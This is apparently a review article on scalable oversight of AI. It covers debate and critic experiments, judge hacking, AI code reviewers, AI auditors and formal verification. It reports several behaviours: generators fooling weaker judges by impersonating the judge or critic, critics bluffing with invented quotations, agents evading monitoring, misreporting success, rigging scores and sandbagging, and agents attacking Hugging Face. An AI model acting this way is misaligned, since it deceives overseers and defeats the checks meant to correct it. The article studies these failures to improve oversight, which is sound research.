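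People who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Most of the difference came from the necklace story, where the heel marks were the decisive clue. In the story about a missing school quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The overall difference therefore doesn't show that telling judges to focus on physical evidence would help in general.

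Judges were poor at detecting the tactics. Of those who had read a debate with a tactic, 55% reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who had read an ordinary debate. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a tactic. These judges chose that side less often than others did (48% compared with 63%), which might mean that spotting a tactic helps people resist it. But they answered the question after choosing a winner, and people may be more inclined to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

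People who correctly identified the manipulative side weren't more accurate either. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else. Discounting a manipulative argument helps only when its conclusion is false, and otherwise makes people less accurate.

In the detective debates, judges' confidence was not a guide to their accuracy. The most confident judges were right less than half of the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to side with the debater who had used a tactic. Giving confident jurors more weight could therefore have made the jury less accurate. It worked reasonably well in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when they counted only judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

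The paper also reports a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the culprit, spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories instead of the order. Having only four stories also limits how far any of these results generalise.

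### How both 2026 results can be right

One experiment suggests that debate helps people, and the other suggests that it leaves them open to manipulation. Both can be true because the experiments measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. The detective experiment compared debates that contained a tactic with debates that didn't. It didn't collect judges' opinions beforehand and had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether debate is better or worse than the alternatives.

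The tasks also differed. Judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment could compare the arguments with what they already knew about the world. Judges of the detective debates knew only the facts that the debaters had chosen to mention, and these facts implicated both suspects to some extent. The researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story found most suspicious. Presentation can influence the verdict more when the evidence is that evenly balanced.

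The detective debaters also had much less freedom. They followed a plan that specified what each sentence should do, and they couldn't introduce new evidence in their rebuttals. Most importantly, when the researchers added a tactic to one side, they left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent couldn't object that an argument was padded with jargon or that a third explanation was possible. The tactics might have had less effect if the opponent could have responded.

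The detective experiment may have underestimated the danger in other respects. Its tactics were ordinary and were applied without any knowledge of the individual judge. The researchers did select their rewritten arguments, keeping a debate only if the tactic persuaded at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off, but a model in training could try far more arguments and learn which ones win.

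The two effects are also about the same size. The 324 people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates scored about nine percentage points above chance, and the tactics shifted verdicts by about nine points. If a dishonest debater could achieve the same shift on Carro and colleagues' questions, and the honest one gained nothing in return, people's accuracy would fall to about chance.

But the honest debater could learn to be more persuasive too. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, though the judges were models and the debaters had verified quotations. The two 2026 experiments did not test this with people, because they did not train their debaters to win.

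## Experiments that trained models against a critic and a weaker judge

Researchers have to train debaters to win before they can test how well a judge withstands skilled debaters, and this training takes far more verdicts than people can supply. In one small experiment from 2026, the judge rated 64 answers at every training step, or 9,600 over 150 steps. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues spent about 50 minutes on each program. At that rate, 9,600 reviews would take one person about four years of full-time work. Google DeepMind also points out that an AI agent's single attempt at a task can be millions of tokens long, which makes quick human verdicts impractical.

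Researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. It is usually weaker than the model they are training, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The researchers choose tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and hide the answers from the judge. They can then measure how often the judge is wrong throughout training.

A model judge can't show how well people would judge. It may miss tricks that a person would notice at once, and resist others that work on people. It also resembles the generator more than a person does, because the two models usually have similar designs and training data. Google DeepMind acknowledges this, but expects developers to use existing models to judge new ones, with people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results. If developers do this, these experiments partly test how AI output will be judged in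 practice.

### Debates without training

In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported on five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair solved programming problems or visual puzzles. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for or against it. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, there was no critic, and the model that wrote the solution argued for it. No model had to defend an answer that it considered wrong.

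The paper scores judges by macro-F1, which a judge can't raise by approving everything. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. The F1 for wrong answers is twice the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, divided by the sum of all wrong answers and all rejections. The F1 for right answers is calculated the same way from approvals. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all of them is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge who rejects 12 wrong answers and 12 right ones is also 80% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.71.

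The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. The first figure is without a critic and the second is with one.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Verdicts the judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
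| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges caught rose by 7 to 10 points, and the judges rejected about as many right answers as before.

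The paper gives two conditions for a critic to help. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge was by itself. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairs, including these two.

The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claim instead of repeating it. If a critic says a program fails on a particular input, the judge can work through the program with that input. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs often just noted that the critic disagreed. They checked less with a critic than without one, much as people made fewer corrections of their own when an AI system helped them.

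Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more than the other. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added a mathematics task and restated the result as a threshold of judge capability above which debate helps. That is less encouraging for oversight, because the judges who most need a critic may be unable to use one.

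Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdicts directly, without a judge. A judge is worth keeping because the critic might mislead, but nobody had trained these critics to win.

Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

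Earlier results were weaker. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate when the judge was a weak model that could see the same material as the debaters. In other experiments of that period, much of debate's success came from debaters quoting a story that the judge couldn't read.

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates about technical topics to model judges, with mixed results:

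| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so an honest debater could do little to improve their accuracy, while a dishonest one could persuade them to abandon many correct answers. People started close to 50% and had more room to improve. Gemma also had more room to improve than the other models, but it ended up slightly below chance. This fits the idea of a threshold, and it is also a reason not to assume that people and weak models respond to a debate in the same way.

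When a critic is much more capable than its judge, the judge has more to learn from it but may also find it harder to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues measured such gaps with chess-style Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. They compared four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate. In all four games, it succeeded less often as the stronger model improved.

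### Training against a judge alone

In training, the generator can also learn which wrong answers the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied this without a critic. Wang trained two small generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Their reward was the judge's estimate of whether an answer was right. Wang used eight judges, in 12 combinations with the generators, and all but one were at least as large as the generator.

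The table shows how often the judges caught the smaller generator's wrong answers at a threshold where each judge initially approved 80% of right answers.

| Judge | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after 100–150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 55% | 1% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 74% | 14% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 84% | 53% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55% | 9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 72% | 24% |
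| OLMo, 1 billion | 57% | 1% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 73% | 11% |

The generators could fool a judge with a simple arithmetic error. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The larger generator correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the largest Qwen judge accepted the wrong total.

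Accuracy on new problems didn't detectably improve in any of the 12 combinations. With the smallest OLMo judge, it fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the generators for correct answers instead, the larger generator improved by about five percentage points, so the judges' errors probably explain why it hadn't improved before. The smaller generator didn't measurably improve even then.

Judge hacking might depend on how far the generator's ability exceeds the judge's, or just on how good the judge is. Wang found that judges that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training were less badly fooled by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. It is less clear what determines how quickly a judge is fooled. In one comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its generator reached the threshold for being fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would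 expect if the gap determined the speed. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations, and Wang had no clean test of a judge weaker than its generator.

A better judge therefore reduces the damage but does not prevent it. A judge's size only roughly predicts how good it is. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters caught 53%, 24% and 11% of wrong answers after training, although their catch rates had been much closer together before it.

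### Training a generator and a critic together

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained by debating copies of themselves. The researchers assigned the models the answers to reading questions that they had to argue for, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own, which is what a developer would want.

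Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026, using difficult competition mathematics. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the generator, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The training went as follows:

1. Alice reasons privately about a problem and then writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
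3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model that plays Alice and Bob. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never changes.

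The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. That run shows roughly how well Alice would have done with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
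|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak by 4.7 points, and adding a critic raised it by 2.1. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the loss caused by the judge's errors. This percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with true answers, three with the judge alone and four with a critic. Google DeepMind estimated a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but acknowledged that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

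### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

A two-point gain would be small for the extra computing required, but the critic helped more after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, Alice's accuracy then fell while her reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept her accuracy near its peak.

A developer with an answer key can measure accuracy during training and stop when it peaks. Writing contracts has no answer key, so a developer training a model to do it sees only the reward, which is highest when the judge is most thoroughly fooled. For tasks like this, it is safer to use a method whose accuracy doesn't fall when training goes on too long.

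Google DeepMind measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one.

Without a critic, Alice began inserting comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone, took shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice didn't impersonate anyone, but she still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed.

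To keep the game stable, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower when they trained with a critic, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. These differences alone could have delayed judge hacking. But Alice and Bob had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy stayed level after that, so slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

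Simpler remedies failed. When the judge picked the better of two solutions from Alice, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster than it did without the steps.

Google DeepMind also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and in one case revealed it by writing that she "was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she soon learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because a model that has acquired a goal during training may not give it up as readily as Alice gave up a goal set by a prompt.

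### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit on critiques, his grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, probably because Bob won whatever she wrote, so her right and wrong solutions earned nearly the same reward and she had little to learn from.

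The researchers responded by limiting the length of critiques. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. Google DeepMind thinks debate training with current models will lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players with limits like these.

The 150-word cap stops a critic from winning with padding, but it can also stop the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. While the warning about the "/safedir" function fits easily, an explanation of how several parts of a large program interact to create a security hole might not.

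Bob often pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but even with the cap he also quibbled about the wording of problems and demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the solution. In one version of his instructions, he was an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded, whichever instructions he had, because conceding lost him the reward.

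Google DeepMind's post about the experiment compares Bob to a defence lawyer, who has to make the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer of the debate, so Bob's honesty matters only through its effect on her. This reasoning doesn't apply to a critic that advises people, because they would read its objections.

In concurrent work that Google DeepMind describes, Wells and colleagues also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable. Google DeepMind suspects that the problems were too easy for the generator, which led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning.

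A generator can improve while its judge gets worse, because training only requires right answers to get more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 97% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, only about 27% of the verdicts are correct. But a right solution gets more than three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. This difference could disappear as the critic improves, as it seems to have done when Bob had no word limit.

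Weakening the judge made Bob's behaviour worse. Google DeepMind switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve problems itself. Bob then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed to reply, her accuracy rose nearly to what she achieved with the normal judge and no reply, even though her replies were also full of bold type and accusations.

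A reply made no difference with the normal judge, just as extra rounds made none in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Replies may therefore matter mainly for judges who would otherwise believe a false objection, which could easily include people without expertise in the subject.

Google DeepMind also tested whether Bob could learn to be more helpful if his reward depended on the truth. He learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. So a critic may correctly classify a solution as wrong and still fail to convince the judge, which resembles the critique–discrimination gap that Saunders and colleagues measured with people. Google DeepMind doesn't know whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to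 learn from.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training a critic is expensive and teaches it to exploit the judge, so an untrained critic would be preferable if it were good enough. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model acted as the judge and scored the results. Picking the highest-scoring solution imitates a generator that has learned to get high scores from the judge, and picking the most damaging critique imitates a critic that has learned to win.

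On programming problems, when the judge had no critic, picking from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, a small-scale example of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs.

Arcadia Alignment calls its result on improving the critic inconclusive. The experiment had only 28 questions, and some may have been so easy that a better critic had nothing to add. The critic also had no private reasoning, so it often raised several false objections before it found a real flaw, and by then the judge might discount its objections. Larger samples would be expensive because one question, with replies included, needed about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

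Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion. In its preliminary runs, training against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training with no critic, and sometimes worse. An experiment in *RLAC* suggests how both findings could be right. A generator was trained to write programs while a critic proposed tests that the programs might fail. When the critic was frozen, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, as the generator learned to pass the kinds of test the critic proposed. When the critic kept learning, the share stayed above 39%.

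Arcadia Alignment's generator could not adapt in this way, because its solutions already existed when the critic saw them. An untrained critic may therefore be enough for picking the best of a few answers, but lose its value over a long training run. By one measure, the learning critic in *RLAC* had a small benefit. The final generator passed 93.3% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 92.1% when it had trained against the frozen critic.

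### Objections that a validator can check

A critic can win with capital letters or invented quotations only if they sway the judge. *RLAC* avoids this by having an external validator check the flaw that the critic names. If the validator confirms the flaw, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. Otherwise, the critic receives 0 and the generator receives 1.

For example, when the generator writes a short biography, the critic picks the claim it rates most likely to be false, and the validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets no reward for attacking a true claim, however persuasive the attack. The generator can't predict which claim the critic will pick, so it has to get all of them right.

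*RLAC* raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65% to 89%, slightly more than the 87% that another method achieved by checking every fact. It needed about 77,000 checks during training, compared with 439,000 for the other method.

One comparison of critics tested a frozen critic against one that kept learning. Biographies written after training with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but they contained fewer correct facts in total (about 18 instead of 22) because the generator had learned to say less. An overseer who looked only at the error rate would have preferred this generator, even though it was the worse of the two.

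The training depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, training made the biographies slightly less accurate. For questions that no validator of this kind can settle, such as whether a contract clause is fair, a person would have to give the verdicts, and the critic could again pick the questions that people tend to get wrong.

### Models that settle their own disagreements

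*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces debate with collaboration. Two models that have reached different answers identify exactly where they disagree, examine the evidence and may change their answers. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, both models had to defend their original answers to the end.

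The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. They tested two pairs of models and two weak judges.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Judge after the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
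| Better model of each pair alone | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but the judge contributed very little to this. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and in the results reported for one judge, that judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the right answer.

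The results depended on the pair. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 67.6% together, compared with 64.9% for the better of the two alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 56.5%, below the 64.4% Claude reached alone, because GPT-4o easily switched its answers, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and Claude sometimes adopted its wrong answers. Stronger judges could make more use of an argument between the models, and with them debate did slightly better than collaboration.

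Jiang and colleagues assume the models are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat their method as easily as it could defeat debate. They also didn't train the models. If a developer rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their answer, the models could earn nearly the full reward by agreeing on any answer.

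## Evidence from AI review in everyday use

Companies already use AI critics on real work, and on far more of it than any experiment has covered. Their records show how many comments a critic makes, what it costs to run and what people do with its criticism. They can't show what share of flaws the critic catches, because nobody knows how many flaws both the critic and the people missed.

### Comments that lead to a change

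*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI built from its coding agent, Codex. It checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 a day for outside users. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the rest of the codebase and run programs. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities than when it saw only the proposed change.

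Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share of comments that were correct could be higher or lower, because an author may change sound code to avoid an argument, or ignore a correct comment about something minor. Authors also often used Codex to make these changes, so the same model may have written, criticised and revised some of the code.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer is about as effective on AI-written code as on people's code, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ. The figures don't show whether the other 64% of Codex's pull requests were sound or contained flaws that the reviewer missed. The generator and the reviewer are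 the same underlying model, so they may well miss the same flaws. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, but has no direct way to measure this.

OpenAI also tested the reviewer with different computing budgets. The reviewer found a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used, which supports the assumption that checking is easier than writing. However, the known problems were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the test left out any problems the earlier reviewer had missed. Cutting the budget also reduced performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code.

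The best field evidence about flaws that review missed is what happens after a change is accepted. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes now need a follow-up bug fix, but they give no figure, and better code generation could also explain the drop. Counting follow-up fixes also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer leaves some bugs out

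OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss more bugs so that a larger share of its comments would be right. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a check that is slow or noisy, however good it is in principle. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value, which they define as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

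Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves 12.5 minutes on average, while one with a 30% chance loses 2.5 minutes. The break-even chance is one in three. If the bug is a security hole that would take 100 hours to clean up, the reviewer should report it even if there is only about a 1 in 240 chance that it is real.

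How readily an AI reviewer should comment depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. A reviewer tuned for ordinary bugs may raise too few concerns to catch rare, catastrophic ones. But people would soon stop reading a reviewer that was right once in 240 comments.

This problem doesn't arise when the critic's output goes to a training process instead of a person. For training, OpenAI prefers automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same critic for training and for human review, partly because a generator trained to satisfy an oversensitive critic may start writing overcautious code.

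### Five false flags for every real one

False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in a similar share.

Suppose a company has 10,000 records of its agents' work, and 100 of them contain misconduct. An AI auditor with a catch rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 98 of the bad records, but also 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The table compares this with a case where misconduct is twice as common, and with an auditor that catches less misconduct but raises fewer false alarms.

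| Bad records in 10,000 | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 5% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 200 | 98% | 5% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |

If checking a record takes half an hour, an auditor would need about 300 hours to check the 593 flags in the first row, 94% less than the 5,000 hours needed for all 10,000 records. But 83% of the flags are false alarms, so the auditor could easily become careless and dismiss the real ones too.

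The rates in the first row are realistic. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five AI models as auditors on records from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in these records. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (here, cheating on a test task) and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, with three false alarms for every two real catches. At the rates in the example, that ratio would mean about 3% of the records were bad.

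Some of the misconduct was easy to recognise. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rigged its own score and described this in its reasoning, and all the auditors caught it. The sandbagging was mostly artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted those instructions from its reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a model that decides to hide its abilities. The catch rates also depend on METR's labels, so misconduct that the human reviewers missed would count as good behaviour.

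Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not for catching nearly every case. An overseer can estimate prevalence without knowing which flags are correct. The overseer subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of records flagged, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the example, the auditor flags 5.93% of the records, so the estimate is (5.93 − 5)/(98 − 5), or 1%, the true rate.

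The estimate is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate, though. If the rate on the company's records is 6%, the auditor flags 6.92% of them, and an overseer who assumes 5% will conclude that misconduct is twice as common as it is. Having people check a random sample of the flags would reveal the mistake.

People can also catch problems that an automated auditor misses by reading the transcripts it ranks as most suspicious. In a test by Anthropic, an automated auditor alone exposed only one of three models that engaged in sabotage. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts the auditor had scored as most concerning.

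A critic that is usually right can still produce more work than people can handle. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible security holes in 281 open-source projects. By May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, which Anthropic attributed to a shortage of people. About 19,000 of those would be real if the same percentage held.

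### When nobody can read the evidence

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices over six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes what it was like to depend on AI for the analysis.

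The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave the job to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

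The investigators tried to check this analysis by hand, but short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without their context, and the agents' reports were long, hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR therefore had to defer substantially to the agents. The assumption that a judge can confirm a finding once somebody has pointed it out did not hold here.

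METR did catch some of the agents' errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that it missed other errors, and thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the ones it caught.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one episode that METR considered plainly malicious and deceptive, the analyst didn't make this clear. A second analyst who reviewed the episode said the first might have *overstated* how concerning it was. Adding the second analyst made the error worse, probably because both had the same bias.

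GPT-5.6 Sol had a further conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR saw no sign that its analysts had lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

Still, METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the available time without AI. The realistic alternative was to read a small sample, which might have missed how the agents worked together. The report's accuracy is unknown because there is no answer key.

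### Whether reviewing AI erodes the skill to review it

People who rely on AI may also become worse at checking it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she argued that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

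They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training produces more such plans. This would be a form of judge hacking in which the judge also gets worse over time. The loop is plausible, but they cite no case where anyone has measured all of it.

This position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence concerns attention rather than skill. Programmers report that approving an agent's actions is tedious, and some assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A break or a different task might restore their attention. The paper also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but that finding doesn't show how well they could find errors or whether the effect lasts.

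To show that skill has declined, researchers have to test people without AI after they have used it for some time. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of such a decline in medicine and found only one study. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI assistance. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

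A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the patients and the seasons may have differed between the two groups. Spotting growths on a screen is also different from judging an argument about a program. The study is a reason to monitor reviewers' skill, though it doesn't prove that reviewing AI output harms it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must follow and approve as they happen. This difference could make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing which ones they had missed. Reviewers may therefore improve if somebody tells them about their mistakes, although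 in ordinary work there is often nobody who can.

To help with this, an employer can use one of the position paper's remedies, which is to plant known errors in AI output and record which ones reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and also find 120 natural ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, there were about 200 natural errors and the reviewers missed about 80. The estimate is rough because planted errors are often easier or harder to find than natural ones, but it gives an employer some idea of the catch rate in everyday work and whether it is falling.

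Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI and having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Recording their judgement first didn't stop the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment from deferring to a failing system.

### Proofs that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace most of the human checking. In formal verification, someone states a property in a precise mathematical language and writes a proof that a piece of software has it. A small, trusted program then checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether the writer is honest or whether anyone can follow the proof.

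Formal software verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Unlike these tests, a proof can cover every possible input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The core of the Rocq proof assistant checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

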